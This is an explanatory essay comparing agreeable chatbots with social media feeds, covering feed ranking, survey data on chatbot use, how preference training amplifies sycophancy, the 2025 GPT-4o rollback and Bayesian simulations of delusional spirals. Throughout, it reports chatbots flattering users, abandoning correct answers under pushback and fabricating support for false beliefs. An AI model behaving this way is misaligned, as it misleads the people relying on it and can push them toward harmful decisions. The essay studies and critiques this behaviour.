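# Chatbots That Agree With Their Users: How Their Harms Compare With Those of Social Media

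## What is being compared: a feed of other people's posts and a chatbot that answers you

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Chatbots have existed since the 1960s, but they became a mass product only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By late 2025, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude together had billions of monthly users, according to *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026). People use them for homework and spreadsheets. They also talk to them about political opinions, bad moods and quarrels with their partners, and the chatbots tend to side with the user.

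Critics have long suspected social media of hardening opinions and making teenagers lonely. Whether an agreeable chatbot does the same things in a different way, or does something to people that social media does not, depends a good deal on how the two products work.

### How a feed works

A feed is the stream of other people's posts that a social media platform, such as Instagram, TikTok, Facebook or X, selects and orders for each user. When a user opens the app, the platform's software gathers posts she might see, some from accounts she follows and many from strangers. A statistical model then estimates how likely she is to like each post, comment on it, share it or watch it to the end, based on what she and similar users did before. The software multiplies each of those chances by a weight the company has chosen, adds up the results for each post and puts the post with the highest total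 at the top.

Suppose a company counts one comment as worth five likes. A photograph of a dog has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment, so it scores 0.10 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.15. An angry post about parking has a 4% chance of each, so it scores 0.04 + 5 × 0.04 = 0.24. The parking post goes first, although fewer people will like it. Real systems use many more signals, but the arithmetic is similar. Likes and comments are forms of engagement, which means measured use of a product, such as clicks, time spent, messages or return visits. Companies often design their products to increase engagement.

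Other people write the posts in a social media feed, and the platform chooses which ones to show. It can show a user a thousand people who agree with her, or just as easily someone who makes her furious, if that gets her to comment.

### How a chatbot conversation works

In a chatbot conversation, the user says something and a language model writes the reply. A language model is a program that calculates what text is likely to follow a given stretch of text, and it builds its reply piece by piece by repeating this calculation. The text it works from includes the company's standing instructions, the conversation so far and, if the product has a memory, notes or extracts from earlier conversations. If a woman writes that her manager humiliated her in a meeting, the model calculates its reply from her description, including the word "humiliated", without the manager's version unless she supplies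 it. With memory switched on, her account may still shape a reply she gets next month about whether to resign.

A chatbot's reply fits the user's own words so closely that it is hard to see it as the output of a calculation. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, describe the "ELIZA effect", in which users read more understanding or empathy into a program than its workings justify. The effect is named after a therapist program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. Freire, Nahon and colleagues argue that fluent dialogue and memory-like personalisation strengthen it, and that knowing the other party is a machine may not be enough to prevent it. People reading a feed can also misjudge whoever wrote a post, but the writer is usually a real person.

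Web search makes a useful third case, because it also responds to a request without (traditionally) holding a conversation.

| | Feed | Chatbot | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the content? | Other users, publishers, advertisers | The model | Authors of web pages, plus a model where there is an AI summary |
| Does it answer the user's own words? | No, it follows past behaviour | Yes, in every reply | Partly: it matches the query to existing pages |
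| Who else sees it? | Often many other users | Normally no other user | Anyone who opens the same page |
| Can strangers object? | Yes, in comments and posts of their own | No, unless the user shares the chat | Sometimes on the page, and rival pages sit beside it |
| What can the company measure? | Likes, comments, shares, viewing time | Messages, ratings of replies, return visits, the text itself | Queries, clicks, return visits |

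Ghosh and colleagues emphasize the contrast with search engines. A search engine returns a list of sources for the user to compare, while a chatbot usually returns one answer and leaves out the alternatives without saying so. The user can dispute the answer, but the friendly question-and-answer format gives little hint that this is expected, and Ghosh and colleagues think that getting a different view takes some skill. That last claim seems too strong, since anyone can type "what is the best case against this?", and doing so is less work than reading ten web pages. But the user has to think of asking, whereas on social media a stranger will often raise the objection uninvited.

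These columns overlap. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center study (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that six in ten US adults read the AI summaries that now appear above search results, so much of "search" already means reading one answer that a model wrote. On X, users can summon the chatbot Grok into a public thread, where everyone can see its reply and anyone can criticize it. The most important comparison for what follows is between ordinary private chats and ordinary ranked feeds.

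### Two ways of agreeing too much

In AI research, sycophancy is a system's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user more than the facts or the situation warrant. Social sycophancy means affirming the user's actions, perspective or self-image, rather than agreeing with a factual claim.

An invented case shows the difference. A man lent his brother £2,000 on a handshake, and the brother has stopped paying it back. The man tells a chatbot that a loan with nothing in writing is not legally binding, so he has told the whole family that his brother is a thief. His message contains a legal claim and an account of what he did. The claim is wrong in many countries, where a spoken loan can be binding even if it is harder to prove. A chatbot that confirms the claim is being sycophantic about a fact, and the man could discover the mistake on a legal advice website.

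Now suppose the chatbot gets the law right, then adds that speaking up took courage and that he was only protecting himself. No website can show that this addition is false, but it is still social sycophancy, because the model has only one side of a family quarrel and has approved a serious accusation on that basis. The brother might have an answer, such as having lost his job in March, but he is not in the conversation. If the man had written that his brother forged his signature and emptied his account, the same response might have been fair. Researchers find social sycophancy harder to measure because distinguishing it from support requires knowledge of the situation.

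They also use "sycophancy" to count different things. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, summarises a study by Fanous and colleagues of chatbots answering questions in mathematics and medicine. They defined sycophancy as sacrificing truthfulness for agreement, but they also counted exchanges in which the user was right and the chatbot changed its answer to agree, which they called "progressive" sycophancy. On the definition above, agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault, so their headline rate of 58% of interactions overstates the problem. Cheng and colleagues, whom Iyer also covers, came much closer to the brother's case by measuring the share of replies that explicitly affirm what the user did, compared with the judgements of a crowd of human raters.

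The security expert Bruce Schneier quotes a real reply of this sort in his blog post *AI Chatbots and Trust*. A user had asked about pretending to be unemployed to a girlfriend for two years. The model's answer was that this was "unconventional" and came from "a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. The wording is measured, and a reader could easily take it for a neutral assessment. Participants in the research Schneier discusses rated sycophantic and balanced replies as equally neutral.

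### How many people ask chatbots for advice or company

Gallup, the polling firm, worked with the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital to survey more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports that 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Around 93% had at least one strong friendship in person, so the typical young user is not socially isolated. Only 20% of young people in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom used AI daily, against almost 40% in Brazil. Many of the other surveys are American, so their results may not hold elsewhere.

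Many children in the United States start using chatbots early, although the most popular ones officially require users to be at least 13. *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (Youth AI Safety Institute, 2026) reports the results of a survey by Common Sense Media, an advocacy group for children's online safety. In a nationally representative sample of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17, 36% of 9-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds used chatbots. Nearly half of teenagers used one every week.

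It is much less certain how many young people turn to chatbots for comfort. The JED Foundation, a mental health charity, surveyed 5,500 schoolchildren aged 9 to 17 and found that nearly two-thirds used chatbots both for schoolwork and either as companions or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed, according to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). Pew's *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports far lower rates from an autumn 2025 survey of 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17. Although 64% used chatbots at all, 16% had used them for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. The Rithm Project's survey, which appears in Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026), found that 18% used them for "personal and relational support".

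Use has probably grown since Pew's survey, but a fivefold rise in a year is unlikely, so the wording of the questions probably accounts for much of the gap. A 15-year-old in Texas told NPR that before a chemistry test he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK. He was using a chatbot while anxious, which is what the JED Foundation asked about, but he might not call that getting emotional support.

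The same thing happens with adults. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, classed 27% of US adult internet users as "AI companion users", meaning they had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusing themselves. Within that group, 38% had sought advice on personal matters and 20% had turned to AI when lonely, or about 10% and 5% of all adult internet users. Pew's figures are similar. Gottfried and colleagues found that one in ten US adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice, and Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 4% use them for companionship. Among adults under 30, 20% use them for emotional support or advice and 7% for companionship, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional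 support* (2026).

The US figure from the narrow questions is therefore roughly one in ten adults overall and one in five among the youngest adults. About half of US adults do not use chatbots at all.

Most of this happens on general-purpose products. A companion chatbot is one that people design or use as a friend, partner or confidant, and some companies sell chatbots for that purpose. But 83% of the companion users in the Elon survey had used ChatGPT in the past six months, while only 8% had used Character.AI, a service built around invented characters. Of these companion users, 35% said that their chatbot sometimes agreed with them too much. That figure leaves out many cases if people often mistake sycophantic replies for neutral ones.

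The average child is not yet nearly as attached to chatbots as to video feeds. In the Common Sense Media survey, 4% named ChatGPT as the one platform they could not live without, while 32% of teenagers and 66% of those aged 9 to 12 named YouTube. Only 11% of teenage users enjoyed AI "a lot". These numbers are some evidence against the view that chatbots will repeat the history of social media, though an average can easily hide a small group of very attached users.

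### Compared with what?

A chatbot can look harmful or harmless depending on what it replaces. Many surveys compare users with non-users, which gives only weak evidence about cause. Young people in the Gallup study who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but the researchers could not tell whether loneliness had led them to use AI, whether AI had affected their social lives or whether something else had caused both. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning people to conditions by chance, but researchers still have to decide what the other group does. That group might do nothing, search the web, scroll a feed or talk to a friend, and the trial would address a different question in each case.

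A lonely person's realistic alternative to a chatbot is often a feed. Six in ten of Gallup's respondents often or always scroll through online content when lonely, and those who scroll rated it about as helpful as others rated seeing people in person. These ratings reflect how each activity felt and don't show that the two work equally well. The comparison also depends on the type of social media. In the Latin American data in the World Happiness Report (2026), platforms that people use to connect with each other are associated with greater happiness, while heavy use of platforms with algorithmic feeds tends to be associated with less. An hour with a chatbot might be better than an hour on TikTok and worse than an hour messaging a cousin.

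For advice about a quarrel, the natural comparison is a friend. Friends flatter too, and they often know only one side, but they may have met the other person and will still be around if the advice goes badly. Cheng and colleagues used crowdsourced judgements as their human standard, so their comparison is with strangers, and a loyal friend might well be more partial. Some people would not ask a friend at all. In the Elon group, 39% had told AI things they would not tell other people. For those conversations, the alternative may be telling no one. A mildly flattering chatbot could be better than that, or it could be the reason the person never tells anyone else.

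### Three meanings of "distinct"

When people call the harms of chatbots distinct from those of social media, they may mean that chatbots cause a new kind of harm. One possible example is a false belief that grows over weeks of private conversation with a chatbot that keeps affirming it and draws on its earlier affirmations to write the next reply. A feed has no exact counterpart, since nobody writes each post in response to one user's last sentence. But even this harm may not be new, because two people can talk each other into a delusion without a computer.

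They may mean instead that a familiar harm has become stronger or more common. One-sided information is much older than the internet, but a chatbot might deliver it more persuasively or to more people. Schneier's warning is largely of this kind. He expects AI to affect us in the ways social media did "and many more besides", with worse results. Supporting such a claim requires measuring both products, or at least having comparable measurements of each, so a study that finds harm from a chatbot alone cannot establish that chatbots do more harm than feeds.

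Ghosh and colleagues likewise separate problems that chatbots introduce from known ones that they make worse, but one of their examples shows how easily the two are confused. They class fake intimate images as a new way of causing harm because a chatbot lets people without technical skill produce them in minutes. People were already making such images with other software. By that reasoning, the chatbot has made an old abuse much more common, which may be just as serious as introducing a new one but is a different claim.

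The remaining possibility is that a familiar harm is no worse than before but needs a different remedy. For example, a user might become more certain of a one-sided political view. If a feed is responsible, a regulator could require the platform to offer posts in chronological order, or a moderator could attach a correction that every reader sees. If a chatbot is responsible, someone would have to change how the model replies, because a private chat has no posts to reorder and no other readers.

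## Why chatbots agree, and how that differs from ranking a feed

A company that wants its chatbot to agree less has to change the language model or its instructions. The way a model responds comes mostly from training, which usually has three stages. In pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it on example conversations, so that it answers a question instead of continuing it. In preference training, they adjust the model to favour answers that people, or a model of their judgements, rate higher. Researchers have mostly blamed this last stage for sycophancy.

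### From a choice between two answers to a score

For example, developers have the model write two replies to the man who called his brother a thief over an unpaid loan. Reply A is praise for his courage in speaking up, and reply B is a question about what reasons his brother might have. A rater picks the better reply, and other raters do the same for many thousands of pairs.

Nobody can rate every reply a model will ever write, so the developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It gives each reply a score. If a is the score of reply A and b is the score of reply B, then

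P(a rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

where e is about 2.718. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of three points gives 95%. OpenAI's researchers used this method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. If 60% of raters prefer the reply about courage, it should end up about 0.41 points ahead.

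In the last step, the language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the training software makes high-scoring replies more likely. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show that, in an idealised case, a reply's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(β × score), where β is how hard the developers optimise for the score. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common form of preference training.

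Suppose the two replies are the only possible ones, and the model starts out praising the man's courage 30% of the time. With β at 1, that rises to 39%. With β at 5, it rises to 76%, even though only 60% of raters preferred that reply. If 60% had instead preferred the question about the brother, a β of 5 would have cut the praise to 5%. If the model had never praised him before optimisation, the rate would have stayed at zero.

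### Do raters prefer agreement?

Sycophancy grows in this process only if sycophantic answers score higher. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found early evidence that they sometimes do. They took 15,000 human comparisons from data Anthropic had released and had GPT-4 label each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, then tested which features predicted the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

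Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. The model scored a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the persuasive reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the persuasive reply higher 45% of the time. The test was severe because the researchers had picked each sycophantic reply from 4,096 attempts.

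Later work suggests the bias is less consistent. Shapira and colleagues took a set of questions that each contained a user's mistake, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, and correction scored higher on the rest. When they selected the best-scoring reply from increasingly large batches, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others, as the formula predicts.

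*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, compared three sets of human choices between pairs of answers. In the Anthropic data, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two models' answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which drew on annotators in five countries. Much of this preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right and agreement was the better answer. But when users made mistaken claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and slightly negative in Community Alignment.

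One possible reason is that Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues suspect that this makes ratings more biased, since a person who holds a mistaken belief will tend to prefer an answer that agrees with it. The Meta results are consistent with this idea but don't test it, because the datasets also differ in their questions and instructions. If they are right, thumbs-up ratings collected inside a chatbot are a particularly risky source of training data.

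### How much is there before preference training?

Sharma and colleagues noticed that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) followed this up with three small models whose developers had published a version from each stage of training. They ran three sycophancy tests on every version, for a total of nine comparisons. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of them, by 4.2 points on average. On a test of social sycophancy, the model OLMo 3 scored 53% after pretraining, 84% after supervised fine-tuning and 88% after preference training.

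The fine-tuning examples are a likely explanation. Yang and colleagues measured how strongly each training dataset activated a pattern inside the model that they had linked to sycophancy. The four highest-scoring datasets for every model came from supervised fine-tuning, and the top ones tended to contain subjective material and words such as "pleased" and "glad". Each model was also trained on between 7 and 43 times as many examples at this stage as in preference training.

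This is good evidence that preference training isn't the only cause, but it doesn't rule out the influence of human raters. Larger models that had been through preference training wrote many of the fine-tuning examples, so a small model could be copying an agreeable manner that raters had rewarded in a larger one. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that their results may not apply to larger models.

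### What happened to GPT-4o

The best-known failure began on 24 and 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. By OpenAI's count, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to limit the damage. The next day it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

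OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once and gives each a weight, much as a social media company weights likes and comments. The update combined changes to how OpenAI used feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

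Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a flattering reply scores one point lower than a frank one on the older signals and two points higher on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If those ratings make up a tenth of the total, the flattering reply scores 0.7 points lower overall (0.9 × −1 + 0.1 × 2). If they make up four tenths, it scores 0.2 points higher. The flattering reply can therefore win even though nobody has told the model to flatter and each signal may be useful on its own.

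OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. The standard evaluations looked good, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. None of the evaluations that could influence the launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it based on the users' response. The company later called that decision "the wrong call".

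The user trial was badly suited to catching this fault. It relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it mostly measured whether people liked the replies, and the replies' appeal was part of the problem. OpenAI's explanation is therefore plausible, but it is the company's early assessment of its own mistake and gives no figures for how much each change contributed.

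### Warmth and memory

Developers can also make a model more sycophantic without collecting any ratings. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote chatbots' replies from real conversations in a friendlier style, aiming to keep the content the same. They fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies, then tested the models on medicine, trivia, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories.

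The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, depending on the task. The warm versions' error rates were 7.43 percentage points higher on average. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London," and to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad. The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than most of these averages.

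The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, with one exception, so the training had not simply made them less capable. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold, blunt versions of the same conversations. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than before. The most likely explanation for the warm models' extra errors is that, in the human writing these models learn from, people who sound kind often avoid contradicting each other. An earlier version of the research, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), found that just instructing a model to be warm had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

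The models date from 2024, and a company could train for warmth while checking that the answers stay correct. But people may not easily tell warmth from sycophancy. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 877 participants, in which chatbots that people rated more sycophantic also tended to seem more empathetic.

Memory can add to the problem after training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages designed to get a model to agree when it shouldn't, each in the voice of an invented person. They sent these to 14 models, with and without a paragraph describing that person. The description raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. Agreement rose in every model, by 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and by 21.4 points in GPT-4o Mini. A description of somebody else made little difference, and a long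 conversation about science and mathematics slightly reduced agreement, so the length of the added text alone can't explain the effect.

The effect shrank when a long conversation separated the description from the message. Real memories may also be sparser or less accurate than these profiles. Other studies have mostly found similar effects. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) links memory profiles to more agreement, but not in Llama 4 Scout, perhaps because that model built poor profiles. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested three popular memory systems and concluded that they may increase sycophancy. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said that memory had worsened sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

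Feeds use profiles too. If a woman's profile indicates that she distrusts her doctor, a feed can show her posts by people who feel the same. A chatbot with the same information in its memory can write her a new argument for ignoring this week's prescription.

### How sycophantic are recent models?

Most published rates come from models that companies have since replaced. In the tests by Sharma and colleagues, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user asked whether it was sure. The newest results vary widely.

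| Test | What counts as sycophancy | Models | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts (Yang and colleagues) | Dropping a correct answer in mathematics or medicine when the user objects | Three small open models | 42.6% to 67.9% |
| Opinions (Yang and colleagues) | Choosing the user's side when given two options | The same three models | 91.7% to 93.5% |
| Mixed claims (Bhattacharjee and colleagues) | Failing to challenge a claim that calls for it | 14 models, including Claude 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.18% to 47.88% |

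The first row leaves out cases where a model rightly changed a wrong answer, so it avoids the main flaw in the 58% figure from Fanous and colleagues. The opinion rates are less alarming than they look, because a model that ignored the user's views would still score about 50%. Yang and colleagues also dropped any answer that did not take a clear side, so a model that usually declines to choose could get a high score from the few times it does choose.

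The third row is the best guide to commercial chatbots, although Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since. An AI grader produced these rates, and it agreed with the majority of human judges on 92% of the examples they checked. The messages were designed to elicit sycophancy, so the rates do not measure how often ordinary users meet it. The average rate was 34.2% when the invented person seemed unwilling to hear disagreement and 14.0% when the person seemed open to it.

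### Is it all engagement optimisation?

A feed is close to literally built to maximise engagement, because it ranks posts by predicted reactions. Showing people things they hate can therefore work well. The angry post about parking ranked above the photograph of the dog because an annoyed comment counts as much as a friendly one. People often say that chatbots are built to maximise engagement too, but a chatbot reply that annoyed the user that much would probably get a thumbs-down, and preference training would make replies like it rarer. Training on approval pushes a chatbot towards saying things people like to hear.

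OpenAI says it judges answers by whether they are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its published rules for model behaviour, and by whether users like them. It looks at usage patterns later, when it tests a new version on some users before release. A version that people use more could be chosen at that point even if nobody had trained it to keep them talking. After the rollback, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That could favour honest replies, because a man whose chatbot talked him out of a bad loan may be grateful a year later. But long-term satisfaction is much harder to measure than a thumbs-up, and outsiders cannot check how much weight OpenAI gives it.

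The incentive also depends on who pays. With a flat monthly subscription, an extra message uses computing power and earns the company nothing, so the company has little reason to drag out a conversation. It still needs the customer to renew, and flattery might help. When a chatbot carries advertising, each extra message is another chance to show an advert, so the incentive looks much more like a feed's. Business customers give the company a reason to make its chatbot less agreeable, since a firm that pays for help with its accounts loses money if the model approves a wrong figure. These incentives are inferred from how the products charge, and they do not show that any company has made its chatbot more agreeable to increase its revenue.

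### Did companies choose this?

Schneier argues that nothing about generative AI makes chatbots sycophantic, and that "it's a design decision by the companies", made for profit. In Shapira and colleagues' analysis, by contrast, a reward model that favours agreement may be working properly, because it is reproducing a bias in the human choices it learned from.

The first half of Schneier's claim is too strong. The three models that Yang and colleagues studied already sided with the user on about 72% of opinion questions after pretraining, before they were trained to act as assistants. Instructions that sound harmless can also introduce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write marking schemes for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The scheme for social harmony rewarded replies that avoid corrections "even when the user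 is factually wrong". They then trained a small model using an AI judge that followed schemes of this kind. The model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the schemes rewarded the opposite values. The researchers had deliberately picked 20 values that were likely to cause trouble, and randomly chosen values had mixed effects.

Schneier's claim about responsibility is better supported. Given the same messages, some recent models almost never agreed inappropriately, while others did so nearly half the time. Some of that difference may reflect how well each model can spot a false claim, but it is too large for sycophancy to be unavoidable in the technology. Developers choose the training examples, the raters and the weights. Yang and colleagues add that blaming human preferences shifts attention from developers, who tend to gain from the extra engagement, to users,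 who suffer most of the harm.

Schneier offers no evidence for the profit motive, and the GPT-4o episode is ambiguous. OpenAI released the update because users liked it, despite its own testers' doubts, as Schneier would expect. It then withdrew the update within days, though a company interested only in short-term engagement would have been slow to pull a version users liked. But OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons to withdraw a model that was embarrassing it.

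## How repeated agreement can raise confidence without adding knowledge

Most people learn to discount praise from a friend who likes everything. A chatbot's agreement is harder to discount because it usually comes with facts, examples and arguments, which look like evidence. Two research teams have used mathematical models of belief to study a user who treats this material as evidence. Both found that she can become almost certain of something false, even if she reasons perfectly from what the chatbot tells her.

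### How evidence should change a belief

Bayesian updating is the standard rule for how far a piece of evidence should shift a belief. Suppose a woman inherits an old watercolour and thinks there is a 50% chance that J. M. W. Turner painted it. She then finds a dealer's label on the back, of a kind that 60% of genuine Turners and 40% of copies have. Among 100 genuine pictures and 100 copies, 60 genuine ones and 40 copies would have the label, so she should now be 60% confident that hers is genuine.

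The sum is quicker with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of it if the claim is false)

A 50% belief has odds of 1. The label multiplies those odds by 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5, which raises the belief to 60%. Another independent clue of equal strength would raise the odds to 2.25, or 69%. An equally strong clue against Turner would divide the odds by 1.5.

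This only works if she is right about how the evidence reached her. If her brother-in-law glued the label on to cheer her up, she would have found it whether or not Turner painted the picture. The two chances are equal, so she should multiply the odds by 1 and stay as unsure as before. If she doesn't know he did this, she will follow the rule correctly and still end up too confident.

### A conversation in four steps

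Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a model of this problem to help explain documented cases in which people came to hold outlandish beliefs after long chats. Their simulated user is an ideal Bayesian, meaning that she applies the rule without error. She is considering a question with two possible answers, and starts at 50%. In terms of the watercolour, the truth is that the picture is a copy. Each round of conversation has four steps:

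1. The user states a view. The simulation picks it at random in line with her confidence, so if she is 70% sure of Turner, she says "Turner" 70% of the time.
2. The bot privately draws two facts. Because the picture is a copy, each fact has a 2/5 chance of pointing to Turner and a 3/5 chance of pointing to a copy.
3. The bot picks one claim to send. An impartial reply reports one of the two facts at random. A sycophantic reply makes whichever claim will most increase her belief in the view she has just stated.
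4. The user updates her odds and the next round begins.

Chandra and colleagues tried two kinds of sycophantic bot. One could fabricate claims, so it always had something to support the user's view. The other could state only true facts and had to choose between the two it had drawn. If the user said the picture was a Turner in one round and a copy in the next, a sycophantic reply would switch to supporting "copy", because neither bot aimed to convince her that it was a Turner.

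They varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps. At each setting they ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds and counted how often the user reached 99% confidence in the false answer. They called this outcome a "catastrophic" delusional spiral. A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which a user grows steadily more confident of a false belief that the chatbot keeps affirming.

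### Twelve confirmations

In this model, a naive user assumes that every reply is impartial, so each claim in favour of Turner multiplies her odds by 1.5 and each claim against divides them by 1.5. She needs odds of 99 to 1 to be 99% confident. Eleven more confirmations than contradictions bring her odds to about 86 to 1, and twelve bring them to about 130 to 1, or 99.2% confidence. If she keeps saying "Turner" to a bot that always fabricates support, she passes 99% in twelve rounds.

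The strictly factual bot takes longer. It can support Turner unless both of its facts point to a copy, which happens 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time. So if she keeps saying "Turner", it supports her in 64% of rounds, compared with 40% for an impartial bot. Over 100 rounds, the impartial bot would give her about 40 facts for Turner and 60 against, and she would end up fairly sure that the picture is a copy. The sycophantic bot would give her about 64 for and 36 against, all of them true. That lead of 28 is more than twice what she needs to be 99% confident in the wrong answer.

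The simulated user does not always say "Turner", though, because her statements depend on her confidence. When she says "copy", the factual bot can support her 84% of the time, because more of the facts favour that answer. Averaged over both statements, a factual bot that is always sycophantic moves her towards the truth when she is less than about 71% confident in Turner, and away from it when she is more confident. Three confirmations at the start would take her from 50% to 77%, so a little early bad luck can decide how the whole conversation goes. With a bot that always fabricates support, the tipping point is 50%, so even the first reply can decide it.

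### Naive and informed users

Chandra and colleagues also simulated an informed user, who knows how a sycophantic bot chooses its replies but doesn't know how often this one chooses them that way. She starts by treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After each reply, she updates her beliefs about both the question and the bot. If the bot's claims keep matching what she has just said, she concludes that it is flattering her and gives its claims less weight.

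| Chance of reaching 99% confidence in the false answer | Bot that can fabricate | Strictly factual bot |
|---|---|---|
| Naive user | Rises with sycophancy, to 50% when every reply is sycophantic | Lower, but still rises with sycophancy |
| Informed user | Below 1.5%; rises at first, then declines once about 60% of replies are sycophantic | Below 1.5%, but higher than with the fabricating bot |

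The 50% in the top row is expected from a bot that ignores the facts completely, because the user becomes certain of one of the two answers by chance.

False claims caused some of the harm by themselves. Naive users sometimes spiralled even when a bot made up claims at random, regardless of what the user had said. At every setting above zero, they spiralled more often when a sycophantic bot made up claims to fit their views, so tailoring the claims added to the harm.

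The bottom row is more reassuring than the paper's title. Even a naive user talking to an impartial bot can see a misleading run of facts, and the chance that misleading facts ever outnumber the others by twelve is (2/3)^12, or about 0.8%. An informed user with a sycophantic bot therefore faces roughly the same risk. Chandra and colleagues argue that a small increase in risk affects many people when a product has a billion users, and they doubt that warnings or fact-checking would be enough. That is fair, but these percentages can't be used to estimate how many people are harmed, because the team chose the settings arbitrarily. They report that the patterns don't depend much on the exact values, but the overall rates do.

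Oddly, the table shows that an informed user is safer with a bot that makes things up than with one that only tells the truth. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selective facts leave fewer signs of sycophancy for her to detect. She can quickly tell that a bot is sycophantic if it supports her every time, but one that supports her 64% of the time looks a lot like an honest bot describing a world in which she is right.

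### Evidence made from the user's own guess

A chatbot can raise a user's confidence without adding knowledge even when it is not trying to please them. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, analyse a chatbot that assumes the user's guess is true and produces examples that fit it. They prove that a Bayesian user who treats these examples as independent evidence learns nothing on average.

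The watercolour example shows why. Suppose the woman thinks there is a 50% chance that the picture is a Turner, so she is equally likely to say "Turner" or "copy". When she says "Turner", the chatbot makes up a clue of the sort a genuine Turner would yield, and 60% of such clues point to Turner. When she says "copy", it makes up a clue of the sort a copy would yield, and 40% of those point to Turner. Overall, half of the clues point to Turner and raise her belief to 60%, while the other half lower it to 40%, so her average belief stays at 50%. The picture is in fact a copy, so only 40% of real clues from it would point to Turner, and one such clue would lower her average belief to 48%. More real clues would bring her closer to the truth. Made-up clues don't bring her closer on average, because they contain no information about the picture.

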